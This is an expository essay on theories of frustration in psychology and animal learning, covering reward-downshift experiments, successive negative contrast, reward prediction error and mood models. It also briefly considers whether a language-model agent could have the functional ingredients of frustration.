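# Psychological and animal-learning theories of frustration and what they require of a system

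## Frustration as event, inner state and behaviour

Frustration is the reaction of a person or an animal when an expected reward fails to arrive, or when something blocks the way to a goal. Psychologists have studied it in the laboratory for about a century, largely in rats, and their theories disagree about what must happen inside an animal for frustration to occur. In *Frustrative nonreward*, a review of this research, Green, Leibenluft and colleagues (2026) define frustration as a negative emotional state that arises when a reward is unexpectedly missing, smaller than usual, late or out of reach. They define a reward as anything an animal will spend time or effort to get.

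One of the earliest experiments on frustration began as a test of memory. In 1928 O. L. Tinklepaugh, who worked in Edward Tolman's laboratory at the University of California, published a series of tests in which a monkey watched food go into one of two containers and had to choose between them after a delay. Tolman reported in *Habit Formation and Higher Mental Processes in Animals* that the monkeys could manage delays of up to about 24 hours. On some trials Tinklepaugh let the monkey see a piece of banana go in and then secretly swapped it for lettuce. Monkeys normally eat lettuce, though they like it less than banana. Green and colleagues recount that these monkeys refused it and even behaved aggressively toward the experimenter.

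### Why a refused piece of lettuce mattered

In Pavlovian learning, an animal learns that one event predicts another. For example, a tone regularly comes before food, and the food arrives whatever the animal does. In instrumental learning, the outcome depends on a response, as when a rat gets food only if it presses a lever or runs to the end of an alley. Reinforcement is the delivery of an outcome that strengthens what the animal has learned, such as food that makes lever-pressing more frequent. Extinction is the decline of a learned response once the reward stops.

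The dominant idea about instrumental learning at the time was Edward Thorndike's law of effect, which Texas Christian University's timeline *How it all began* quotes from his 1911 book. A response followed by satisfaction becomes more firmly connected with the situation, and a response followed by discomfort becomes less firmly connected. On this view, the reward only strengthens the connection, which contains no record of what the reward was.

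A monkey that had learned only in this way would have a strong tendency to open the correct container, and should then eat the lettuce, a food it normally accepts. Thorndike's law allows the tendency to weaken over later trials, since lettuce satisfies less than banana, but it doesn't explain an immediate refusal. The refusal depended on a banana that was no longer there, so the monkey must have kept some record of it. In the same year and laboratory, M. H. Elliott found that rats used to wet cereal turned away from sunflower seeds, which they would ordinarily accept. Papini (2006), in *Role of Surprising Nonreward in Associative Learning*, describes a later and stronger form of the problem. After a reward shrinks, mammals can perform worse than animals that only ever had the small reward. A model in which rewards merely strengthen bonds and their absence weakens them cannot produce that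 result.

Tolman accepted that rewards matter but disliked Thorndike's account of how they work. In an autobiographical sketch reprinted in *Edward Chace Tolman* (Ritchie, 1964), he mocks the idea that an irrelevant pleasantness hits the animal "as from a squirt gun" once it has reached the goal. On his account, the animal learns to expect that responding to a particular sign in a particular way will lead to a particular goal. He came to treat expectations as "intervening variables", states that stand between what an experimenter can manipulate (the situation, hunger, past training) and the resulting behaviour.

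The lettuce experiment is better evidence that the monkeys expected something than that they felt a particular emotion. A monkey might balk because it has lost something, or simply because it is surprised. According to *Too Good to Be True* (Knight, Klepac and Kralik, 2013), Tinklepaugh saw no clear reaction when his monkeys found the better food in place of the worse, which on its own would point to loss. But Knight and colleagues then ran their own version with two rhesus monkeys. An experimenter showed the monkey a cereal pellet or a miniature marshmallow for three seconds, took it away, and offered either the same food or the other one. The monkey accepted by pressing a button and could refuse by doing nothing for 30 seconds. Both monkeys ended up accepting every kind of offer, but they were slower with the unexpected ones, and they turned their heads and looked away most when the offer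 was better than the food they had just seen. Two monkeys are a small sample, and looking away before taking a marshmallow is much milder than refusing lettuce. Still, the result means that agitation after a switch is not enough to establish frustration, and an experimenter also has to test a switch to better food.

### Three things that go by one name

In everyday speech, "frustration" can refer to the swap of the food, whatever happened inside the monkey, or the refusal. The American Psychological Association's dictionary, as quoted in Skills You Need's *Understanding Frustration*, distinguishes the thwarting itself, which keeps an individual from something that past experience has led it to expect, from the emotional state that the thwarting produces. Writers on aggression have tended to mean the event. *Frustration-aggression hypothesis* (1989), for example, discusses interference with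 the expected attainment of a desired goal. Behaviour should be treated separately because it is most of what anyone can observe in animals.

Green and colleagues admit that their field has used "frustrative nonreward" both for what the experimenter does and for the animal's reaction, and they propose separating the two. They call the procedure a "reward downshift", in which the experimenter omits, reduces or delays a reward, or puts it out of reach, in the presence of cues that used to accompany the better reward. They reserve "frustrative nonreward" for the organism's reaction, which includes emotional, motivational, physiological and behavioural changes.

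A blocked path counts as a downshift on this definition, because the reward still exists but the animal or person cannot reach it. It may be the most potent kind, since people report more frustration when something obstructs a reward than when the reward is omitted or they lose money, especially if they were already close to the reward.

The inner state and the behaviour also need to be separated. Frustration sometimes makes an animal respond more vigorously and sometimes suppresses the same response, depending on the situation, so researchers cannot infer the state directly from the behaviour. They can also ask people how frustrated they feel, but the answers may not match what people do. The affective Posner task, a common laboratory procedure, uses rigged feedback in which a correct response brings a loss on 60% of trials in the frustrating phase. Green and colleagues describe a study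 with this task that recorded midfrontal theta, a brain rhythm of 4 to 8 cycles per second that tends to increase after outcomes that are worse than expected. Stronger theta after an unexpected loss was associated with faster responses on the next trial, while *weaker* theta was associated with more self-reported frustration.

The word "frustrative" marks a further distinction, between a violated expectation and plain nonreward, where no reward comes and none was due. A rat that finds an empty dish in a box where it has never found food experiences plain nonreward. The same empty dish is a downshift if the box held food on the last twenty visits. The two events look identical from the outside and differ only in the animal's history and what it has retained of that history. Green and colleagues observe that many brain-imaging studies have used nonreward as a neutral baseline to compare with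 reward, which makes it hard to tell what effect omitting a reward has.

Their definition also excludes some unpleasant situations. When a person has to name the ink colour of the word "red" printed in blue, two responses compete, and the conflict seems to be mildly aversive. Green and colleagues do not count this as frustrative nonreward because nobody has withheld a reward, although the two may share some brain mechanisms.

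### What a theory requires of a system

One can read a theory of frustration as a list of parts that a system must have. The definition that Green and colleagues give implies three: a store of what the present cues have led to in the past, a comparison of the reward obtained with what is stored, and a reaction that depends on the result. The theory requires these parts in the sense that it does not apply to a system that lacks even one of them, however frustrated the system may look from outside. Each part is a functional ingredient, meaning that one identifies it by what it does in the system, whatever it is made of.

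Tolman's concept of expectation was an early functional ingredient in this sense. Ritchie remarks in a note to the sketch that Tolman's terms named dispositions to behave rather than kinds of internal event. Other psychologists later pursued the point by distinguishing variables defined purely by their relations to stimulus and behaviour from constructs with an assumed inner make-up. Tolman replied that every theory assumes some inner make-up, and that theorists differ only in how openly they admit it.

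He seems to have been right, at least, that different mechanisms can produce similar adjustments, so it matters which one a theory proposes. *Incentive or Habit Learning in Amphibians?* compares rats with toads and suggests that rats must encode something about the reward to behave as they do when it changes, whereas toads may need only habit. In a pure habit, the strength of the behaviour depends only on how often the reward has come and how large it was. A toad that slows down when its reward shrinks may therefore have adjusted to the change without expecting anything.

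Loose wording creates a different problem by letting almost any system qualify as frustrated. A thermostat set to 20 degrees in a room with an open window has a standard, a sensor, a comparison between the two and a response to the discrepancy, and its heater keeps running while the temperature fails to rise. A theory of frustration that required only that a gap between a target and the actual state should change what the system does would be too weak, because it would count this thermostat as frustrated.

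A hungry rat runs to a dish that has held food every day for two weeks and finds it empty. The rat learned its standard from experience with that dish in that place, whereas the thermostat's comes from a dial and no history of cold rooms will change it. The distinction between plain nonreward and a violated expectation therefore does not apply to the thermostat. A discrepancy only makes the thermostat run the heater, for as long as the room stays too cold. The rat will eventually stop visiting the dish, and a reduction in reward can raise a rat's stress hormones, prompt it to explore and shift it toward other sources of reward. The effects of a reduction also combine with those of unrelated stressors. Green and colleagues cite an experiment in which physical restraint before a reward reduction suppressed rats' behaviour, although the same restraint had no such effect on rats whose reward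 stayed the same.

A thermostat would meet more of the requirements if it learned how quickly the room usually warms up and raised an alarm when the warming fell behind its prediction. It would then have a learned expectation and a comparison, but still no broad change of state and no way of giving up. We can describe it part by part like this without first deciding whether it is "really" frustrated. The list of requirements can also be too strict, so that only a mammal could pass, for example if it demands a particular stress hormone. A theorist who thinks the hormone is essential, and not just part of the mechanism rats happen to use, should explain why.

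Even if a system had every functional ingredient of frustration, it might not feel anything. Psychologists have long known that the word "emotion" is used for both functional states and experiences. *Emotion In Man And Animal* notes that it sometimes refers to a distinctive conscious content and sometimes to a state of changed excitability that affects some behaviours more than others, and finds only the second meaning useful. Animal-learning theories mostly use that meaning. When Green and colleagues argue that the observable effects of a downshift justify talk of an internal emotional response, they are arguing for a state that explains behaviour. Even this is open to dispute. *Behavioural responses to unexpected changes in reward quality* reports that researchers often interpret such effects as signs of an aversive state, but cites some who disagree.

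An internal state may drive behaviour without the feeling we would expect to accompany it, even in animals that most people credit with feelings. In the 1960s experimenters stimulated the brains of rats through electrodes, mostly in the lateral hypothalamus. The rats worked eagerly for the stimulation, and when they received it free they would suddenly start to eat, drink or mate. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* holds that the electrodes certainly produced "wanting" but may not have caused much of the pleasure that this behaviour suggests.

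### How a language-model agent works

The same lists of parts apply to artificial systems. Language-model agents are an obvious candidate because they work through long tasks and meet many failures on the way. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Training sets the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. The weights stay fixed during inference, when people use the trained model. To make an agent, a developer runs the model in a loop. The model writes, say, a command to test a piece of code, ordinary software executes the command and appends the result to the text, and the model continues from there. This growing text, called the context, holds the history of the task. For each token, the network computes new internal activity layer by layer, and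 a mechanism called attention lets this computation draw on activity from earlier tokens. Because the weights are fixed, a fifth failed test can affect what the agent does next only through the context and the activity the network computes from it. If the agent has anything like an expectation that the test would pass, that expectation has to come from the weights, the history in the context, or both.

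## How animals react when a reward shrinks

In a 1928 experiment, Elliott had rats run a maze for wet bran mash, then replaced the mash with sunflower seeds. The rats slowed down and entered more blind alleys, and they ended up slower and less accurate than a second group that had run for seeds from the start. Dachowski and Brazier, in *Consummatory incentive contrast*, single out this comparison as one of the experiment's notable features. Later experiments on reward downshifts copied Elliott in including a group that had never had the better food.

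Leo Crespi reported a similar result in 1942 with rats that ran down a straight runway for food. After he cut the amount of food, they came to run more slowly than rats that had received the smaller amount all along. Psychologists call this effect successive negative contrast, and they call the comparison group, which gets the small reward throughout, the unshifted control. Crespi's result is easier to interpret than Elliott's in one respect, because Crespi changed only the amount of food, while Elliott's sunflower seeds and bran mash differed in taste and texture.

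### Why the comparison group matters

Contrast occurs when animals switched from a large reward to a small one run more slowly than animals that have always received the small one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that rats trained with a large reward run at 90 centimetres per second and rats trained with a small one run at 60. If both groups now get the small reward, the first group could slow to 60 simply because the small reward supports less running. But if its speed falls to 45 while the control group still runs at 60, the present reward can't explain the gap, because both groups receive the same food in the same place. The groups differ only in their histories, so something of the old reward must have carried over.

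After the reward is cut, the rats' running speed declines over a series of trials until it is significantly below that of the controls, according to *The effect of chlorpromazine on the depression effect* ("depression effect" is an older name for the phenomenon). A gradual decline makes sense if running depends on what the rat remembers, because the food is at the far end of the runway and the rat doesn't find the smaller reward until the end of its first run after the cut.

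Crespi's results for increases in reward were less secure. Rats moved to a larger reward ran faster than rats that had always had it, an effect called positive contrast, but Kenneth Spence objected in 1956 that earlier experimenters had given their rats too little training before the shift. Wheeler explains in a thesis that Crespi's rats had not yet reached their top speed and may have kept improving with practice. The objection weakens the evidence for negative contrast much less, since extra practice should make a rat faster. Later experimenters did find positive contrast, particularly with long runways or a constant delay before the food.

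### Drinking, running, choosing and pressing

Brain researchers commonly use a version that measures drinking instead of running. Green and colleagues describe a typical schedule in which rats drink a 32% sucrose solution in ten five-minute sessions and then get a 2% solution. Many laboratories use 4% instead. In *Emotional Reactivity to Incentive Downshift in Adult Rats* (2019), for example, half the rats drank 32% sucrose for ten days and half drank 4%, and the experimenters measured how many millilitres each rat drank in the five minutes after it first touched the tube. Rats switched from the strong solution to the weak one drink less of it than the controls do, and they show a stress response. Their intake recovers over the next few sessions.

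The recovery can be quick. In *Hypoalgesia Induced by Reward Devaluation in Rats* (2016), the experimenters gave rats 32% sucrose for 16 sessions and then switched them to 4%. These rats drank significantly less than the controls in the first session after the switch, but the difference was no longer significant in the second or third. Handling can also change the time course, at least in mice. *Negative mood affects the expression of negative but not positive emotions* (2020) compared mice picked up by the tail with mice moved in a tunnel, measuring lick cluster size, the number of licks in a burst of drinking. After a switch from 32% to 4%, both groups at first had smaller clusters than their controls, but only the tail-handled mice still did in the second period of testing. A temporary effect fits the idea that the animal revises its expectation, because intake should have stayed low if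 the strong solution had permanently spoiled the weak one.

Modern runway experiments work much like Crespi's. In one, also part of the 2019 rat study, some rats ran for 12 pellets and others for a single pellet until the tenth day of training, when the experimenters cut the larger reward to one pellet as well. Measures of running and drinking can give different results. Flaherty and Caprio reported in 1976 that rats switched from 32% to 4% sucrose showed contrast in how much they drank but not in how fast they ran to it. Most other attempts to get runway contrast with liquid rewards have also failed. A lack of contrast in one design is therefore weak evidence that the animal expected nothing.

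A third design gives the rat a choice. One lever signals 12 pellets and another signals 2, and occasionally the rat can press either lever in a test where neither brings food. At first rats press the 12-pellet lever more. The experimenter then cuts that lever's reward to 2 pellets, the same as the other's. Green and colleagues report that the rats come to prefer the lever whose reward never changed. A rat that had only updated its estimates would have no reason to prefer either lever. General sluggishness doesn't explain the result either, since it should reduce pressing on both. The choice task also seems to depend on different brain mechanisms from drinking, because disrupting the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory, prevents the switch in preference but leaves drinking contrast intact.

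Mármol Contreras, Vasquez and colleagues (2023), in *Bar press durations as a reliable and robust measure*, measured how long a rat holds the bar down each time it presses. Sixteen hungry male rats worked for banana-flavoured pellets, half of them for four pellets at a time and half for one. A first attempt to reduce the reward failed because it required 20 presses per reward and the rats earned too few rewards. The researchers lowered the requirement to 12 presses, restored the original rewards for four sessions and then gave every rat one pellet at a time. They divided each rat's average press duration after the change by its average over the previous two sessions. The rats whose reward had shrunk held the bar longer than before, while the controls did not, and the difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.04).

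Both groups had to press 12 times per reward and earned similar numbers of rewards after the downshift, so fatigue seems unlikely to explain the longer presses. In another test, rats pressed for hours without any sucrose before they began to receive it again. Their presses then became shorter even though they were still working, which is hard to reconcile with fatigue. Mármol Contreras and colleagues call their ratio a "frustration index", but it measures a change in pressing, and inferring frustration from it requires ruling out other causes. The downshift result comes from a second attempt, with 15 rats after one was excluded.

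### Explanations that need no emotion

One rival explanation, called generalization decrement, is that learned behavior weakens when conditions differ from those in which it was learned. Rats in the large-reward group learned to run while the effects of recent large meals were part of their situation. A small meal puts them in partly unfamiliar conditions, so their running weakens. This explanation predicts that they will fall below the controls, whose conditions haven't changed, and recover as they learn to run under the new conditions. It also fits an experiment by Gonzalez, Gleitman and Bitterman (1962), which Wheeler describes. When they reduced a large reward in many small steps, the rats slowed gradually without showing contrast.

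That experiment doesn't decide the matter, because a rat that revises its expectation after each small cut is never badly disappointed. Upward shifts are more informative. On this account, a sudden increase in reward should disrupt performance just as a decrease does, because both change the situation, yet rats moved to a larger reward can outrun their controls. The lever experiment is also hard to explain on this account, since a general change in conditions should weaken both responses. Mármol Contreras and colleagues tested the account more directly. They replaced lights that marked each quarter of a rat's progress toward a reward with a single signal at the end, and press durations did not change. But losing some lights may be a smaller change for a hungry rat than losing three pellets out of four, so the test rules out only the crudest version of the explanation.

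Sensory contrast is a simpler explanation. A weak sugar solution might taste even weaker to an animal used to a strong one, much as a dim room looks darker to someone who has just come in from the sun. This could contribute to the drinking effect, and it might help explain why drinking shows contrast after changes in sucrose that don't affect running speed. The rest of the evidence is harder to reconcile with this explanation. The next drinking session is usually a day later, which is a long time for a taste to linger. The lever tests involve nothing to taste, and rats in the runway slow down before they reach the food, which tastes the same whether there are 12 pellets or one.

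The functional-search hypothesis, which is harder to dismiss, holds that an animal that gets less than it expected switches from eating to exploring because better food may be nearby. Rats shifted from 32% to 4% sucrose do drink less, walk about more with their noses to the floor, and sample other places where food might be. A theory that treats the drop in reward as aversive also predicts that animals will avoid the place where it happened. *Behavioural responses to unexpected changes in reward quality* reports that neither rats in a four-armed maze nor starlings with several feeding stations avoided it.

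Its own experiment used 18 pet dogs, which could extract food from four boards laid out in a cross. Each dog got a less preferred food on all five trials in one condition, and in the other got a preferred food on trials one, two and five and the less preferred food on trials three and four. After the downshift, the dogs moved between boards more often than in the unshifted condition, but they ate just as much, spent as long at the boards and were no slower to approach them. That looks more like searching than frustration. The lack of other changes may also reflect a weak test, since two trials give a dog little time to build an expectation, and dogs might express frustration in ways that nobody recorded.

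The evidence suggests that being busy searching elsewhere doesn't fully explain why animals consume less after a reward shrinks. Work with starlings indicates that lack of time doesn't account for their reduced eating, and researchers concluded from a 2013 experiment with rats that the drop in drinking follows directly from the downshift rather than from competing behaviour. The stress response also needs explaining. Charles Flaherty, who studied contrast for decades, proposed that the animal first notices the discrepancy and searches, without necessarily finding the experience aversive, and then becomes stressed if it doesn't find the missing food.

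The search and frustration hypotheses may be compatible, however. Green and colleagues suggest that the aversive reaction evolved to break an animal's attachment to a place that is no longer rewarding, which frees it to look elsewhere. If so, frustration should also increase exploration, so an increase can't distinguish between the two hypotheses. Avoidance is a better test, but the results are mixed. The rats and starlings did not avoid the place where the reward had shrunk. The rats in the lever experiment did turn away from the cue whose reward had shrunk, but a rat searching for something better might also try the other lever.

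### Cucumber and grapes

An animal might judge a reward against what it expected or against what a partner gets. Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal had capuchin monkeys in adjacent enclosures trade tokens with an experimenter for food. When both monkeys got cucumber, they usually cooperated. When the neighbour got a grape for the same task, the monkey still getting cucumber more often refused to return the token or take the food. Brosnan and de Waal attributed the refusals to inequity aversion, a resistance to getting less than a partner. But if seeing the grapes led the monkey to expect one, it would have reason to refuse cucumber even with no neighbour present, much as Tinklepaugh's monkeys refused lettuce after seeing banana.

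McGetrick and Range (2018) report in *Inequity aversion in dogs* that several groups have failed to reproduce the capuchin result. One of these groups, Roma, Silberberg and colleagues, favoured frustration as the explanation. Defenders of inequity aversion reply that in many of these experiments the monkeys received food without having to do a task, and that monkeys object to unequal rewards only when they have to work for them. Experiments with chimpanzees and long-tailed macaques support a role for effort. But some experiments that included a task also found no inequity aversion, so the lack of a task cannot fully explain the failures.

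Experiments with dogs allow a cleaner comparison. Range and colleagues had a dog give its paw on command for nothing while a second dog got bread for doing the same. The first dog stopped sooner than it did when it worked alone without reward, even though the experimenter also picked up a piece of bread in the solo condition and moved it to where the partner would have been. Seeing food it didn't receive was therefore not enough to produce the full effect. The same pattern appeared in a replication with 32 new dogs. But the dogs kept working for bread when their partner got sausage, which is the closest equivalent of the cucumber and the grape, so the result can't be assumed to hold for capuchins.

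Contrast could therefore still explain the capuchins' refusals. In both accounts, the monkey compares its cucumber with something better. The accounts differ over whether that is a grape the monkey expected for itself or the one its neighbour received. The refusal would be frustration, as Green and colleagues define it, only if the monkey was comparing the cucumber with a grape it expected.

### What the effect requires

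A system that shows successive negative contrast must retain something specific about the earlier reward. A count of past successes isn't enough, because the control animals have succeeded just as often. This record can also persist after its effect on behavior disappears. Wagner and Thomas, in *Reward magnitude shifts*, trained one group of rats with large rewards and another with small ones, then gave both groups small rewards until they ran at the same speed. When both groups then received large rewards, the rats that had received them before sped up faster.

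The system must also compare the stored value with the present reward, and the stored value must change slowly enough that the two differ when the reward shrinks. The rats whose reward shrank in small steps lost as much in total as rats given a single large cut, but they had time to adjust to each step.

These two parts are still not enough. If a learner only moved its estimate partway toward each new reward, the estimate would fall to the value of the small reward and stop there. The learner would slow down like the toad whose habit has weakened, and would end up performing as well as the unshifted controls. To fall below them, it also needs a reaction to the discrepancy that pushes behaviour past the level appropriate to the new reward and then fades. This reaction could be longer bar presses or a switch to another lever, as long as it does not appear in animals that get the same reward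 now but never had a better one.

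## Negative reward prediction error as the core of frustration

A learner that moves its estimate partway toward each new reward remembers an expectation and compares each reward with it. Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how an agent can learn from reward by trial and error, defines both the expectation and the comparison precisely. Neuroscientists have found brain signals that closely resemble one quantity in this theory, the reward prediction error. One simple hypothesis is therefore that frustration is identical to a negative prediction error.

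### The error and the update

Suppose an agent moves through a series of states, such as positions in a runway, and sometimes receives a reward. The value of a state s, written V(s), is the agent's estimate of all the reward that will follow from it, with later rewards counting for less. When the agent moves from s to the next state, s′, the temporal-difference error is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward the agent receives on that step, and V(s′) is its estimate for the state it has just reached. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward one step later is worth compared with the same reward now. The error δ is therefore what the agent got, plus what it can now expect, minus what it expected before. The agent then corrects its old estimate:

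V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves.

The term γV(s′) lets the equation cover a blocked path as well as a missing reward. If a door closes in front of a rat halfway down a runway, r is zero, just as it would be with the door open. But V(s′) is now much lower, so δ is negative before any food is due. Discounting also makes the error larger when the door closes near the goal, because with γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth about 0.35 ten steps away and 0.9 one step away.

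If a rat has learned to expect a reward of 0.8 and starts to receive 0.2, δ on the first trial is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, since nothing follows the reward and γV(s′) is zero. With a learning rate α of 0.5, the estimate falls by 0.3, to 0.5. It falls to 0.35 on the second trial and 0.275 on the third. Each trial removes half the remaining gap, so after n trials the estimate is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5ⁿ, which approaches 0.2 but never drops below it. A different learning rate changes only the speed of the approach.

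The unshifted control's estimate stays at 0.2, so a rat whose running speed depended only on V would never show negative contrast. To produce negative contrast, the error signal must also affect behaviour other than through V.

### Dopamine cells and the habenula

The best-known evidence for such a signal comes from Wolfram Schultz's recordings of dopamine cells in the midbrains of monkeys. At first the cells fired in a burst when the monkey received juice. Once a cue reliably predicted the juice, they fired in a burst at the cue instead and responded very little to juice that arrived on time. When the predicted juice did not arrive, their firing dropped below its resting rate at about the moment the juice was due. No external event marked that moment, so the drop must depend on a stored expectation of when the juice would come.

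The habenula, a small structure near the thalamus, shows the opposite pattern. Green and colleagues report that its activity encodes negative prediction errors and suppresses the firing of dopamine cells, and that unexpectedly withholding orange juice activates it in people. A rise in firing may represent a large disappointment better than a dip, because dopamine cells fire only a few times a second at rest and their rate can't fall below zero. Some dopamine cells also fire more after an omission instead of dipping.

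Drugs that raise dopamine levels should mask the dips in dopamine and so weaken learning from bad outcomes. *A neuronal mechanism underlying decision-making deficits during hyperdopaminergic states* reports that cocaine and amphetamine sharply reduced animals' learning rate for losses and left their learning rate for wins unchanged, with both rates estimated by fitting a model to the animals' choices. This supports a role for the dips in correcting expectations, but choices alone can't show whether the drugged animals found the losses any less unpleasant.

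### Adding a mood

An undershoot can occur if a run of bad surprises makes the next reward seem smaller than it is. Eldar and Niv (2015) tested this idea in *Interaction between emotional state and learning underlies mood instability*, in which 56 people played slot machines for 25-cent prizes. After the first game, a rigged wheel of fortune gave half of them $7 and took $7 from the rest. On a scale from −5 to 5, the winners' mood rose by an average of 0.38 and the losers' fell by an average of 0.97. Everyone then played a second game with new machines.

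Later the participants chose between machines from the two games, matched for how often they had paid out. Among people whose answers to a personality questionnaire suggested unstable moods, those who had won on the wheel preferred the machines they had played after it, and those who had lost preferred the machines they had played before it. People with stable moods showed no such bias. The wheel had no detectable effect on participants' estimates of how often each machine paid out, which suggests mood had changed how much a prize seemed to be worth.

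Eldar and Niv's model adds two variables to the learning rule. One is h, a running average of recent errors, and the other is mood, m, which is h squeezed into the range from −1 to 1:

δ = r × f^m − V

h ← h + η(δ − h), with m = tanh(h)

The rate η sets how quickly the average changes, and the constant f sets how strongly mood biases perceived reward. If f is 1, mood has no effect. If f is greater than 1, a bad mood makes rewards seem smaller and a good mood makes them seem larger.

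We can add mood to the earlier rat example, with η = 0.5 and a deliberately strong bias of f = 10. The first small reward still produces an error of −0.6 and an estimate of 0.5. But mood is now negative, so on the second trial the reward of 0.2 counts as only about 0.10. The estimate runs 0.50, 0.30, 0.20, 0.15, 0.14 and then climbs back toward 0.2 as the mood lifts. The control rat has had no recent errors, so its estimate stays at 0.2. The shifted rat's estimate therefore falls below the control's for a while and then recovers, which is the pattern seen in negative contrast.

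The depth of the dip depends heavily on the settings. Among Eldar and Niv's participants whose choices showed a positive bias, f averaged 2.1, and with f = 2 the same rat's estimate falls only to 0.19. If the rewards are counted as 8 and 2 instead of 0.8 and 0.2, the errors are ten times larger and the estimate falls to about 1.2, compared with the control's 2. With a strong enough bias, the estimate never settles. When Eldar and Niv simulated a constant reward of 10 with f = 1.2, value and mood kept swinging indefinitely. They built the model to explain such swings in people, so applying it to rats in a runway is an extrapolation.

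If the extrapolation is right, however, a good mood should make an improved reward seem larger, producing positive contrast, and a bad mood from an unrelated cause should worsen negative contrast, much as tail-handling prolonged it in mice. But *Negative mood affects the expression of negative but not positive emotions* found an effect only on negative emotions, whereas mood in this model affects responses to both good and bad surprises.

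Contrast may not require a mood. The University of Bristol's *Why animals compare the present with the past* describes a model by John McNamara, Tim Fawcett and Alasdair Houston in which both positive and negative contrast emerge as adaptive responses to an uncertain, changing environment. If past conditions help predict future ones, two animals with the same food today but different pasts have reason to behave differently.

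### What happiness ratings follow

Eldar and Niv inferred mood partly from choices. A related line of research repeatedly asks people how happy they are and looks for the events that explain their answers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics*, a study of depression and anxiety. Of the 2,043 participants, 901 only filled in questionnaires. The other 1,142, including 116 patients with affective disorders, also made 90 choices between a certain number of points and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes, such as a sure 45 points or an even chance of 90 or nothing. Every two or three choices, they rated their current happiness from 0 to 100.

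The model treats happiness as a sum in which recent trials count most:

Happiness(t) = β₀ + β_CR Σ λ^(t−j) CR_j + β_EV Σ λ^(t−j) EV_j + β_RPE Σ λ^(t−j) RPE_j + β_t t

Each sum runs over all trials j up to the present trial t. CR is the certain reward, if the person chose it. EV is the expected value of a chosen gamble, and RPE is the gamble's outcome minus EV. A person who takes the gamble above and gets nothing has an EV of 45 and an RPE of −45. The forgetting factor λ, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the influence of old trials fades. β₀ is the person's baseline happiness, and β_t allows for a steady drift over the session. The remaining βs are the weights on CR, EV and RPE.

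The model explained 67% of the variance in ratings on average in the laboratory group, 69% and 64% in two online groups, and 47% in the patients. In every group, reward prediction errors (RPE) had a larger weight than expected values (EV). The outcome of a gamble is its expected value plus the prediction error, so for a single trial the two gamble terms can be rewritten as β_RPE × outcome + (β_EV − β_RPE) × EV. The bracket is negative because β_RPE is larger, so among people who receive the same outcome, those who expected more are less happy. If only the winnings mattered, the two weights would be equal and the EV term would be zero.

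The main result of an earlier experiment of the same kind, with 18,420 participants on smartphones, was that happiness depended on whether things were going better than expected, not on total earnings. *Mood as Representation of Momentum* (Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues, 2016), which summarises this result, proposes that mood represents momentum, the direction in which rewards in general are changing. An animal that finds less fruit than expected on several trees in a row could lower its estimate for each tree separately, but if winter is coming it would do better to lower its estimates for all trees. A bad mood helps it do so by making each new piece of fruit seem smaller. In the worked example, mood brought the estimate down to 0.30 after two trials instead of 0.35.

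Bennett, Davidson and Niv proposed in 2022 that mood instead averages *advantage*, which is how much better an action is than what the agent could typically expect from that situation. Suppose a gambler wins 20 points and then learns that the other option would have won 100. Even if the win was better than expected, the choice was poor, so under this proposal the win should improve the gambler's mood less.

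A third possibility is that mood follows the rewards themselves, with no expectation subtracted. In *Neuro-computational account of how mood fluctuations arise and affect decision making*, Vinckier, Rigoux and colleagues (2018) asked 23 people general-knowledge questions and biased the difficulty and the feedback to create good and bad spells. The researchers had expected prediction errors to matter, but the best model calculated mood from feedback without them, and included an effect of mood on how good the feedback seemed.

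The explanation of contrast requires mood to follow reward prediction errors rather than average rewards. If mood averaged rewards, a rat just switched from a large reward to a small one would still be in a better mood than the control. The small reward should then seem larger to it than to the control, and its estimate should stay above the control's instead of falling below it.

*Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood* (Carrillo, Benhamou and colleagues, 2026) gives further reason for caution. In this study, 163 healthy volunteers did mood-inducing tasks twice, two weeks apart. The tasks were a lottery, a quiz and a set of puzzles with answers ambiguous enough that the experimenters could fix the feedback in advance. The model with feedback alone again performed best. Its weight on feedback was fairly stable, with correlations between the two sessions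 of 0.49 to 0.62.

The undershoot also depends on the effect of mood on perceived reward, but the evidence for this effect was much weaker. Carrillo and colleagues generated artificial ratings from known parameter values and checked whether fitting the model would recover them. With realistic noise, the estimated strength of the effect correlated with its true strength at less than 0.40, partly because a longer memory for past events produces similar ratings. In the real data, the average estimated strength did not differ from zero.

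Expectations may still affect mood despite these results. In the quiz and the puzzles, the researchers used other people's scores or confidence ratings to estimate what participants expected, and a noisy measure of expectation puts any model that uses it at a disadvantage. In the lottery they could calculate expected values exactly, but the winning model outperformed a simple drift over time for only 54% of participants. None of the tasks involved learning, either. Still, a theory that explains contrast by mood's effect on how people experience reward depends on the part of these models that is hardest to measure.

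### Is frustration a negative prediction error?

Negative reward prediction error has many of the properties it would need to be the core of frustration. Dopamine dips when the expected reward is due, and positive errors raise happiness while negative errors lower it. The size of the error also matters. Blain and Rutledge (2020) cite evidence that bad outcomes feel worse when they are unexpected, and that the gap between students' predicted and actual exam performance influences their emotions. The prediction error equation also explains why an obstacle close to the goal is especially frustrating. In one experiment that Green and colleagues describe, people blocked near the reward also responded with more force.

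In the same experiment, the effort people had already put in also increased their frustration. This is difficult to explain by δ alone, because V counts only future reward, so past effort should make no difference to δ. But people who have worked hard for something may come to expect more from it, in which case effort would raise V. To test this, an experimenter would have to measure expectations separately and check whether effort still increased frustration when expectations were equal.

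A more basic objection is that a few lines of code can compute δ and learn from it without any aversive state. In *The pursuit of happiness*, Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022) simulated agents whose rewards had expectations subtracted from them and were also compared with an aspiration level. These agents learned faster than standard ones in many environments. They were also "less happy", but only because the paper equates happiness with this adjusted reward, and the program would run the same way without that label.

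Defenders can reasonably answer that they mean errors in animals, where the signal also affects mood and vigour, but those effects are then part of what makes the state frustration. There is some evidence that people find getting nothing unpleasant in itself. *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* describes a model of how people value waiting for a possible reward. The model did not assume that getting nothing was unpleasant, yet the fitted value of no reward was −0.84, compared with 0.85 for a reward. Fixing the value of no reward at zero made the model fit significantly worse.

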